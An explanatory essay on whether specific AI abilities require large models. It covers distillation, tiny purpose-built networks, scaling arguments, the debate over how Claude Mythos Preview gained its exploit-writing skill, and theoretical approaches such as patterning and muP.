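The last column also counts 40 easier problems from another competition, the AMC. The base model had already solved each of these at least once, so distillation only made it solve them more often. On the AIME problems, distillation extended what the model could do in practice, though 224 failures can't prove that the base model had no chance at all. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters also reached 90 percent after Alibaba's distillation, so doubling the size made no visible difference by then. The researchers' tests for memorised training examples were not very sensitive, which leaves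 some doubt about the exact size of the gains.

The teacher does not have to be larger than the student. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gained 3.6 points when it acted as its own teacher and 13.8 points when the teacher was a sibling model of the same size that its developers had trained to reason at length.

Students also acquire only some of a teacher's abilities, and which ones they acquire depends on the teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two students with 0.6 billion parameters each learned from a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher, and only one of the teachers reasoned before answering. That teacher's student scored 76 on three checks of its summaries, compared with 57 for the other student, but the two sorted text into fixed categories about equally well.

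### The cost of being first

The first-time cost of an ability is everything developers spend before any model has it, including on failed runs. The reproduction cost is what they then spend to give it to another model. Distillation makes the reproduction cost much smaller than the first-time cost.

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-3B's predecessor, which has 1.5 billion parameters and cost $7,800 to train. The base model scored 4.3 percent on the 2025 AIME exam, and the finished model scored 74.4 percent. The original DeepSeek-R1, which is over 400 times larger, scored 70.0 percent. The $7,800 would not have paid for pretraining the base model, let alone for training a model like R1 to show that the ability was within reach. Li and colleagues' distillation also took little compute, about 14 hours on 16 GPUs, partly because R1's solutions were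 available in a public dataset.

Nobody outside Sina can calculate even the cost of reproducing VibeThinker-3B. Raschka points out that the company has not published the total computing time, and its report describes the teachers only as "strong teacher models".

Distillation comes closest to the general method that, under the weak form of the claim, doesn't exist. An engineer can choose an ability, keep the size of the network fixed, and often get at least a good part of the ability. But developing an ability that no model has yet takes more resources than reproducing an existing one.

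### A program as the teacher

If a procedure is simple enough to write down, the teacher can be an ordinary program. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a policy that allows or blocks requests from AI agents based on ten facts, such as the tool, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. The model sees one request and the decision, but not the policy's rules. It has to name a set of facts that is enough to force the decision, with none that are unnecessary. It has 30 turns in which it can submit altered requests or ask whether a set of facts is enough.

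A simple algorithm always finds such a set in ten checks. It starts with all ten facts and removes each in turn, putting a fact back if the rest no longer force the decision. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which got no answers exactly right beforehand, on the algorithm's steps or on correct solutions from Anthropic's Claude models. They then tested it on the same policy and on three public policies it had never seen.

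| Model | Exact answers on the training policy | Exact answers on unseen policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 148 solutions from Claude models | 53% | 50% |
| 4 billion parameters, 148 solutions from the algorithm | 69% | 40% |
| 4 billion parameters, 2,000 solutions from the algorithm | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions but no training on the task | 81% | 100% |

With 148 examples each, the algorithm was a better teacher than the Claude models on the training policy in all three random seeds. But the students had learned a fixed routine for ten facts, and they still made ten checks when a policy had only three. On unseen policies, their answers were usually sufficient but often included unnecessary facts. Haiku 4.5, which had no such routine, handled every unseen case.

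Arunkumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the student that had learned from the Claude models. Their checker never made a mistake, so a wrong reward could not explain a failure. Accuracy rose from 53 to 56 percent, which is within the noise, and the model stopped submitting altered requests and spent all 30 turns on checks. In a second run, which started from a separately trained student, accuracy fell to 6 percent. These runs lasted only 25 steps, with four attempts per request, so they are weak evidence about what longer training could do. They do show that a perfect checker is not enough on its own to produce the ability.

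### Systems built for one task

Some small networks need neither a teacher model nor general pretraining. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained networks with about a million parameters to read a string of nested brackets and output the path to the deepest pair. Some training examples included intermediate steps, each deleting brackets that could not be part of the answer.

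With these steps, the networks averaged 98 percent accuracy on strings whose depth fell between the depths used in training, compared with 80 percent without them. When the researchers replaced the steps with rows of dots, accuracy fell to 4 percent, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra tokens. On strings deeper than any in training, accuracy was 67 percent with the steps and 51 percent without. On shallower strings, which need more steps than the networks had practised, the steps lowered accuracy from 40 percent to 22 percent.

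The best-known purpose-built system is the Tiny Recursive Model (2025), which has 5 million parameters in its Sudoku version and 7 million in its versions for mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. It repeatedly passes its working state through the same small set of layers, and *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports 672 layer applications per Sudoku. Repeated computation therefore makes up for some of the missing parameters.

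The data also reflect what people know about the task. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), the Sudoku training set has 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 altered copies of each, and the test set has 422,786 other puzzles. People can make these copies because they know which changes keep a Sudoku valid, such as swapping all the 3s and 7s.

The original system solved 87.3 percent of these very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 83.8 percent of large mazes. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (May 2026) raised the Sudoku score to 98.75 percent without changing the trained weights. It ran the network 100 times on each puzzle with random noise and kept the answer the network rated highest. The weights already supported the extra ability, and the researchers only had to elicit it. Such systems also take little compute to train. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) trained a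 similar one for Sudoku in two hours on eight GPUs, although training on ARC-AGI took five days.

In ARC-AGI, a model sees about three pairs of coloured grids, then has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The small recursive models became known partly because they did better on this test than large language models of the time. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 at 15.8 percent on the first version and 1.3 percent on the harder second version. But in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the second version, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

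The comparison between the small models and language models was also not quite equal. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the small models' training on ARC-AGI as transductive, meaning they train on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the answers. A language model sees those examples only in its prompt.

An engineer can thus train a network of a few million parameters directly for a narrow ability, if the task can be stated exactly and has an exact answer. The resulting network does nothing else.

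### Refuting the need for scale, or inheriting its results

VibeThinker-3B shows that 3 billion parameters are enough to hold an ability that developers had associated with hundreds of billions. Some people take this as a refutation of scale, but most of the evidence about how the small model acquired the ability suggests that it came from larger models that had developed it first. Falcon-H1R got most of its gain from worked solutions generated by other models. The networks trained without a teacher model or general pretraining each learned only one kind of puzzle.

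This evidence does not show that a teacher model is necessary. Teachers may be the cheapest source of worked solutions, and a small model might reach the same ability by training on solutions written by people, or through much longer reinforcement learning.

An experiment could separate the two readings by training four 3-billion-parameter networks and testing them on new competition problems. One network would get both general pretraining and solutions from a teacher model, one only the pretraining, one only the solutions, and one neither. The pretraining text would have to predate capable language models, because the web now contains many solutions that such models wrote. The networks without general pretraining would need the problems in a formal notation, since they could not read English. The researchers would also have to count the computation that went into the teacher.

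If a small network trained without a teacher matched VibeThinker-3B using far less computation than a large model takes, the ability would not have needed scale. If it matched only after using about as much computation as the teacher had, the ability would still have needed scale, but in the length of training instead of the size of the network. If it never matched, large networks would seem to be needed to develop the ability, even though small ones can hold it.

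None of these groups ran that experiment. DeepSeek ran a partial version with a 32-billion-parameter model, pretrained in both cases, and distillation from R1 clearly beat reinforcement learning alone. This supports the view that small models inherit their abilities from larger ones, but only at one model size and for one training budget. It doesn't show what a longer run without a teacher would have reached.

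## Aimed at or by-product: what frontier training shows

Small models can acquire demanding abilities from larger ones, but someone has to train the larger ones first. The developers of those larger models may have aimed at the abilities, or the abilities may have been a by-product of improving the whole model. Developers who can aim at an ability can usually also choose not to, but a by-product is harder to plan for. Companies publish so little about training that outsiders struggle to tell which happened.

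### The case for general methods

The best-known argument against aiming at particular abilities is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off until search or learning on a much larger scale brought a breakthrough.

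Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper. If the supply stayed constant, he writes, human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". An engineer with a network of fixed size faces that limit, so the tiny hand-built adding networks don't contradict his argument. Sutton would expect such successes to stay narrow.

The line between general methods and built-in knowledge is also blurry. The vision networks that Sutton counts as general use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. This design builds in a very broad piece of human knowledge, that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that the lesson keeps holding but asks what range of problems it holds for. He suggests that designing tools for problems outside that range could teach a different bitter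 lesson.

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, makes a more specific claim. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers who have an architecture that keeps improving with size need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to predict the data well. Under the weak version, researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each component. The strong hypothesis is that scale is enough for sophisticated behaviour in general. This is logically independent of the strong form of the claim about specific abilities, which is that scale is necessary for each one.

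Gwern argues that a model first lowers its loss by learning spelling and common words. The remaining errors take more understanding to avoid, and avoiding each kind lowers the loss very little. Gwern estimates that a model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed by less than 0.02 bits per character. A network may begin with a shortcut such as memorising sums, but no memorised table can cover all the arithmetic on the internet, so a network that has learned to add eventually predicts better.

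This explains why new abilities might appear, but not which ones or when. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. However, the 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. GPT-3 had also gained the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this ability would appear at that point. Gwern's answer to what still larger models would learn was "I don't know".

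The essay also raised the question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards much larger models that handle images and train by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, such as coding, at once. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." This only partly supports the strong hypothesis, because people aim the training when they choose the reinforcement learning tasks.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

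Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much of the progress in language models came from better methods and how much those methods depend on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If a new method needs C/f operations to match what an old one achieves with C, the gain is f. Gundlach and colleagues let f vary with C, though people often quote it as a single number.

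They first trained small networks and changed one component at a time, such as the rule for updating weights or the way the network marks each token's position. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. They then combined these changes with the switch from an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to a transformer. The total gain was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

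Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They extended these trends to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the computation of a notable 2023 model.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
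|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Dividing computation better between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All three multiplied together | about 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. Gwern had remarked that LSTMs, an older kind of network, would probably have worked too, since the advantage of transformers is mostly efficiency. By these estimates that may be right, but LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much computation by 2023.

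#### Why small experiments miss them

Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. The gain from switching is then proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 70 percent of b, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. If the new method needs twice as much computation as the old one at 10^16 operations, a researcher who tests it at that size will reject it. But the two methods need the same amount at 10^17 operations, and at 10^22 the new one needs only 1/32 as much as the old one.

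Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they didn't find one. Among their examples, the transformer was already ahead in small tests, though by much less than at larger scale. The 2020 advice on how to divide computation between model size and data worked about as well as the 2022 advice at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and fell behind only in larger runs. In both cases, researchers needed a lot of computation to learn how much the change helped. These experiments measured loss, so they show only indirectly how hard it is to find a change that produces one chosen ability.

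#### Objections

The figure of 352 comes from extrapolating far beyond the networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and it is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's exponent. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as transformers. Better tuning could narrow the difference, as it did for a common update rule that long looked much worse than another for training transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. They didn't experiment with training data, which they expect to matter, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

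Another reply is that researchers found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. Researchers with fast-growing computing budgets look for methods that will work in the next, larger run and drop the rest. If budgets had stayed flat, the same people might have found more ways to improve small networks. If so, the historical record reflects where researchers looked and is weak evidence of how much a small network could gain.

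*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues' figures leave only about a tenfold gain for everything after the switch to transformers. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first measures time and runs three years longer. But the difference is large enough to suggest that training at a modest, fixed scale had more room for improvement than the 2023 accounting implies. Cunningham and colleagues still agree that progress in methods has historically depended on growing computation.

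### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners, largely because of its skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements made the model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them.

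Their most striking result came from a test in which models tried to write exploits, or working attacks, for known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of its usual protections left out. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes mostly measure how reliably the model could exploit those two. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models after the testers removed those flaws.

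Independent tests also found a gain. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated attack against a company network with no active defenders.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
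|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Reproducing known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated network attack, complete runs | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The last two rows describe the same runs. The ability looks new if only complete runs count, but the step counts show a substantial improvement on something the earlier model could already partly do. The Firefox score is also close to all-or-nothing, so part of that jump may come from the scoring.

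#### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into one index. On exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI judged the gain in finding flaws much less clear. Partner organisations reported far more flaws after the release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the heavily checked curl library.

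Part of the public disagreement arose because people had tested different versions of the model. An early internal version was close to GPT-5.5, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. If the two share the same pretraining, the difference must come from later training, although Epoch AI doesn't say what changed.

#### Millidge's explanation

The researcher Beren Millidge offers a different explanation in a 2026 blog post, which he calls highly speculative and written without inside information. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on security tasks. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attempt worked and there is plenty of software to practise on. Anthropic had already built the systems for training models on ordinary coding, and the coding skill gained from that training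 would have got the model past the exploration barrier.

He also points to the uneven gains in the published results, which he reads as huge in security, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. Larger pretraining runs usually bring broad, modest gains, while in his experience a spike in one ability usually comes from targeted data and practice tasks. He therefore expects openly available models to reach similar security skills within a year, without needing to be as large.

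Anthropic knows how it trained the model and Millidge doesn't, so its statement deserves considerable weight. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training in related skills. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a small team improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. If Mythos Preview had similar training, its skill at writing exploits could be a by-product of deliberate training in a related skill, which would make both accounts partly right.

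The system card shows that the model's gains went beyond security. Anthropic combined hundreds of tests into a general index and found that its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before. This faster improvement supports the view that general ability rose sharply. Anthropic traces the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, but it keeps those advances confidential, so they could be a better architecture, better data or a new kind of training task.

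### Two models of similar general ability

A later release provides a rough natural experiment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it matches or beats the more expensive Claude Mythos 5 on many general tests. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.

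Opus 5 improved at security anyway, but unevenly. According to Quartz (2026), it found flaws 79.4 percent of the time, against 80 percent for Mythos 5, but produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13. Finding flaws therefore seems to come with general ability, while writing exploits apparently needs something more. Epoch AI also saw the clear jump in Mythos Preview in exploit writing. This modestly supports Millidge's view.

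Targeted training may not be the only difference between the two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5, which suggests that it is smaller than Anthropic's largest models, and the ability to write exploits may appear only in larger ones. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the gap only partly to the training that Anthropic avoided. ITPro reports that Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" skills like exploit writing while training Opus 4.7, and some of that work may have carried over to later Opus models. Anthropic has not said that it trained Mythos 5 on security tasks.

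### What would decide between the accounts

The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If the skill is a by-product | If targeted training produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally able models without security training | Similar exploit scores | Much lower exploit scores |
| Smaller open models trained on security tasks | Behind until their general ability catches up | Level with Mythos Preview by about April 2027 |
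| Versions saved during training | Exploit scores rise along with coding and reasoning | Exploit scores jump once security tasks begin |

Outsiders can partly check the first row. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's indexes. It predicts a model's score on a test from

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's overall capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence of what each company optimises for. A similar comparison could show whether Mythos Preview's exploit scores exceed what its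 general ability predicts. A large excess would favour targeted training but wouldn't prove it, since a task with many steps can produce a sharp jump by itself.

Anthropic could settle most of the remaining questions by publishing a few facts. It could say whether any reinforcement learning task rewarded the model for finding or exploiting a flaw, and how much of the training computation went to such tasks. It could also report the exploit score of each saved version, starting with the pretrained model and giving it many attempts per problem. If the pretrained model sometimes succeeded, later training elicited at least part of the ability. The sizes of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 would show whether scale could explain the gap between them.

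The most direct test would post-train two copies of one pretrained model identically, except that only one would practise security tasks. Anthropic could run this test and report the scores without releasing either copy. It has published much less. The system card for Mythos Preview describes the training data as a mix of public, private and model-generated material, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed.

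## What control over capabilities would require, and how far theory has got

If Anthropic published every detail of how it trained Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders could probably work out where the model's skill at writing exploits came from. But to give some other skill to a different network, they would still need a method for working out which training choices produce a chosen ability.

Mathematicians would call finding the training choices that give a network a specific ability an inverse problem. The forward problem is to find out what a network can do given its architecture, data, objective, learning rule and seed. Anyone with enough computation can solve the forward problem by training the network and testing it. The inverse problem may have many solutions, as when Bai and colleagues found two ways to teach the same small transformer to multiply. It may also have none, as when an engineer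 wants a network to store more facts than its weights can hold. Bai and colleagues relied on what people know about long multiplication, but a general method would have to work without such knowledge.

### Controllability and observability

Control theory, the engineering mathematics used to design autopilots and thermostats, has exact terms for these questions. A system's state is the list of numbers describing it at a given moment, and its inputs are whatever the operator can change. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings it to any chosen state in a finite time. It is observable if the operator can work out its state from the available measurements.

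Suppose one heater warms two identical rooms equally, and each room loses half its extra warmth every hour. If x₁ and x₂ are the rooms' temperatures above the outside air, and u is the warmth the heater adds, then

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + u

next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + u

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the difference between the rooms halves every hour, whatever u is. The operator can set the average temperature but cannot keep one room three degrees warmer than the other, so the system is not controllable. A more powerful heater would not help, but a small second heater in one of the rooms would. If the only thermometer reads the average, the system is not observable either, because rooms at 25 and 15 degrees give the same reading as two rooms at 20.

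For linear systems like this one, engineers can answer both questions from the coefficients before they build anything. For a neural network, the state would be the weights, and the inputs would be the data, the step size and any other settings engineers choose. A similar calculation would show, before training, whether any choice of data could give a network of a given size a particular ability. Nobody has such a calculation, and the comparison with heaters also fails in several ways.

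One difference is the random starting point. An operator who knows the starting temperatures can correct for them. Engineers can record every starting weight of a network, but nobody can tell from those weights whether a run will learn to copy a string, as some Pythia seeds did and others did not. A network is fully observable in the technical sense, since anyone training it can read every weight, but people still have to test it to find out what it can do.

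Some changes in training are also hard to undo, whereas the operator of a controllable system can always steer it back to an earlier state. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was much less effective when they started it midway through training, presumably because the network had already learned from the unfiltered text. An engineer can reload a copy saved before a mistake, but this discards everything the network has learned since.

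The target is also much harder to specify. A thermostat's target is a number in the system's state, but a great many settings of a network's weights would give it the ability to find security flaws, and nobody can describe the whole set. Researchers also do not agree on a coarser way to describe a network's insides. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a "feature" among the field's open questions, and they cite evidence that whether differently trained networks appear to form similar internal representations depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

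### Patterning: from a wanted structure back to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, make the problem more tractable by targeting a measurable part of the network's internal structure instead of an ability. They calculate which changes to the training data would produce that structure, and they call this the dual of interpretability, the study of trained networks' internal workings.

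In one method, researchers start from a trained network and sample many nearby settings of its weights, with lower-loss settings more likely to be sampled. They then choose an observable, which is any number calculated from the weights. For an attention head, they use how much the loss rises when only that head's weights vary. The average of this rise over the samples reflects how much freedom the head's weights have.

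A susceptibility is the rate at which such an average changes when one piece of training data counts slightly more. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the network, from

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the observable, ℓ is the loss on that piece of data, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For example, suppose that in half the samples φ is 1 and the loss on the chosen piece is 0.5 above average, while in the other half φ is 3 and the loss is 0.5 below average. The covariance is −0.5, so the susceptibility is +0.5. Giving this piece of data more weight favours the samples that predict it well. In those samples φ is 3, so the average of φ rises.

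Wang and Murfet arrange the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each structure and a column for each piece of data. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in how much each piece of data counts and dμ lists the resulting changes in structure. To work backwards, they use

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of the table. It gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the wanted change in structure.

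#### Weak links and unreachable targets

The size of that change depends on how strongly the data and the structure are linked. The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits the table into pairs, each joining one pattern in the data to one pattern in the network's structure. Each pair has a singular value, σ, which measures the strength of the link. Changing the data along its pattern by some amount moves the structure along the paired pattern by σ times that amount, so producing a given change in the structure requires changing the data by that amount divided by σ.

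Wang and Murfet's language model suggests realistic values for σ. Its strongest pair accounted for 95.8 percent of the variation in susceptibilities, the second for 2.2 percent and the fifth for 0.24 percent. Variation is proportional to the square of σ, so if the strongest pair has a σ of 1, the second has about 0.15 and the fifth about 0.05. The table adds a still weaker pair and shows the data change needed to move each structure by 0.1.

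| Strength of the link (σ) | Data change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 |

Suppose the data change is the fraction by which an engineer raises the weight of the relevant examples. The top row then means 10 percent more weight, and the bottom row means eleven times the original weight. Moving the structure the other way in the bottom row would mean cutting the examples' weight by 1,000 percent, although a cut of 100 percent already removes them. The formula holds only for very small changes, as a straight line matches a curve only near the point where it touches. The change in the bottom row is 100 times as large as the one in the top row and well outside that range, so its real effect could be quite different.

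Measurement error makes weak links even harder to use. If the true σ is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.015, the change needed in the bottom row could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. An error of the same size in a link of strength 1 would hardly matter.

Reweighting the training data cannot produce a change in the model that none of the data influences. Suppose two attention heads respond identically to every piece of training data, and an engineer wants to strengthen the first and weaken the second by the same amount. The formula then gives a data change of zero. If the engineer wants to increase only the first head by 1, the best available change raises both heads by 0.5. Changing the heads separately requires a different kind of intervention. New kinds of text might affect the two heads differently, or the engineer could change the architecture or build in a known attention pattern.

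#### Strengthening or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. The second-strongest pair in its table linked repeated phrases to the induction circuit, the group of heads that copies repeated passages. Applying the formula therefore meant changing how much those phrases counted in training. They trained new networks in which the phrases counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four networks for each setting.

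With the weight set to zero, the networks formed almost no induction heads. At two and four times the usual weight, the heads formed earlier and worked more strongly. Networks typically had one induction head, and sometimes two, at the usual weight, but often had three at four times that weight.

Suppressing the repeated phrases also changed how the networks responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. The ordinary weighting gave the lowest loss of the four weightings on the original text. An engineer who knew how induction works could have guessed that removing repeated phrases would prevent it. The experiment is good evidence that the measurements identify the right data, but weaker evidence that they can find data nobody would have thought of.

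#### Choosing between two rules

In the second experiment, transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, while Nested also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The rules disagree on strings such as "))((", which the training data did not include, so accuracy on those strings shows which rule a network has learned.

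Patterning rests on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics in which each solution has a local learning coefficient, λ. This is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error is halved, so a solution that needs finely tuned weights has a high λ. If two solutions fit n training examples equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable under the theory, by odds of roughly n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With the 200,000 examples used here, a difference of 0.1 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, and a difference of 1 gives 200,000 to 1.

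Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise one rule's λ more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings and compared the three networks that most clearly followed Nested with the three that most clearly followed Equal-Count. The strings that most raised Nested's λ were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The strings that favoured Nested were "almost equal", with counts that differed by only two. They generated many more strings of each type, replaced some of the incorrect strings in the data with them, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

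| Training data | Average accuracy on strings where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 50% |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Both rules give the same answer for every string in the modified data, so no new example showed which rule to follow. The researchers had controlled how the networks generalise by changing how easy each rule was to learn, but the "almost equal" strings worked for a reason they had not predicted. These strings were meant to raise Equal-Count's λ, but λ fell for both rules, and much more for Nested. The researchers suggest that the changes may have been too large for a linear formula.

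The bracket experiment also shows how much the random seed limits control. Some networks trained on the original data followed one rule and others followed another. The "almost equal" strings changed the proportions, but networks still differed in which rule they followed.

#### What both experiments relied on

In both cases, the researchers needed networks that already had the structure they wanted to produce. They measured the induction circuit in a model that had formed it, and found the useful bracket strings by studying networks that had learned each rule. Like distillation, patterning is therefore limited to abilities that some network already has.

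Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment also took the equivalent of about 7.7 billion passes of text through the network, some 500 times the roughly 15 million needed to train the small language model. Wang and Murfet changed the data only once, before training began. They hope to adjust it continuously during training, which would be closer to how a thermostat works.

### Step sizes that carry over from small networks to large ones

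Theory has made more practical progress on the narrower problem of choosing the step size for a large network. A neuron in such a network adds up signals from n others, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their total grows only as √n. Engineers compensate by scaling the starting weights by 1/√n.

A training step moves each of the n weights in the direction that changes the total the same way, so the changes add up. If the update rule moves every weight by about the same amount η, the total shifts by about ηn. A step size that suits a network 256 neurons wide would have 16 times the effect in one 4,096 neurons wide, and training could become unstable. Dividing the step size for those weights by 16 restores the original effect.

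The maximal update parameterization, or muP, is a complete set of rules for the starting weights and step sizes of every layer. Greg Yang and collaborators derived it by asking which rules keep training well behaved as the width grows without limit. According to Simon and colleagues, under any rules that keep training from exploding or stalling, the network's internal features either stay frozen at their random starting point or, as with muP, change during training.

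Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, its weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. So an engineer can influence whether a network learns new features or mostly relies on its random initial ones, without changing its size or its data.

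For transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best step size fell as the networks got wider under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under muP. Engineers can therefore search for a good step size on a small network, where each attempt takes little computation, and reuse it on a large one. The derivation of muP assumes infinite width and does not fully explain why the rules work so well at practical widths. muP also only helps a large network train efficiently, and has no setting that favours one ability over another.

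### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues present muP as part of a wider programme they call learning mechanics. Imbue's *learning mechanics*, which announces their April 2026 paper, says that the field trains networks largely by intuition, trial and error and increasing scale. The researchers want a theory that does for training what mechanics does for moving objects. Their goals include much less trial and error in choosing settings, tools for designing datasets, and firmer foundations for safety work.

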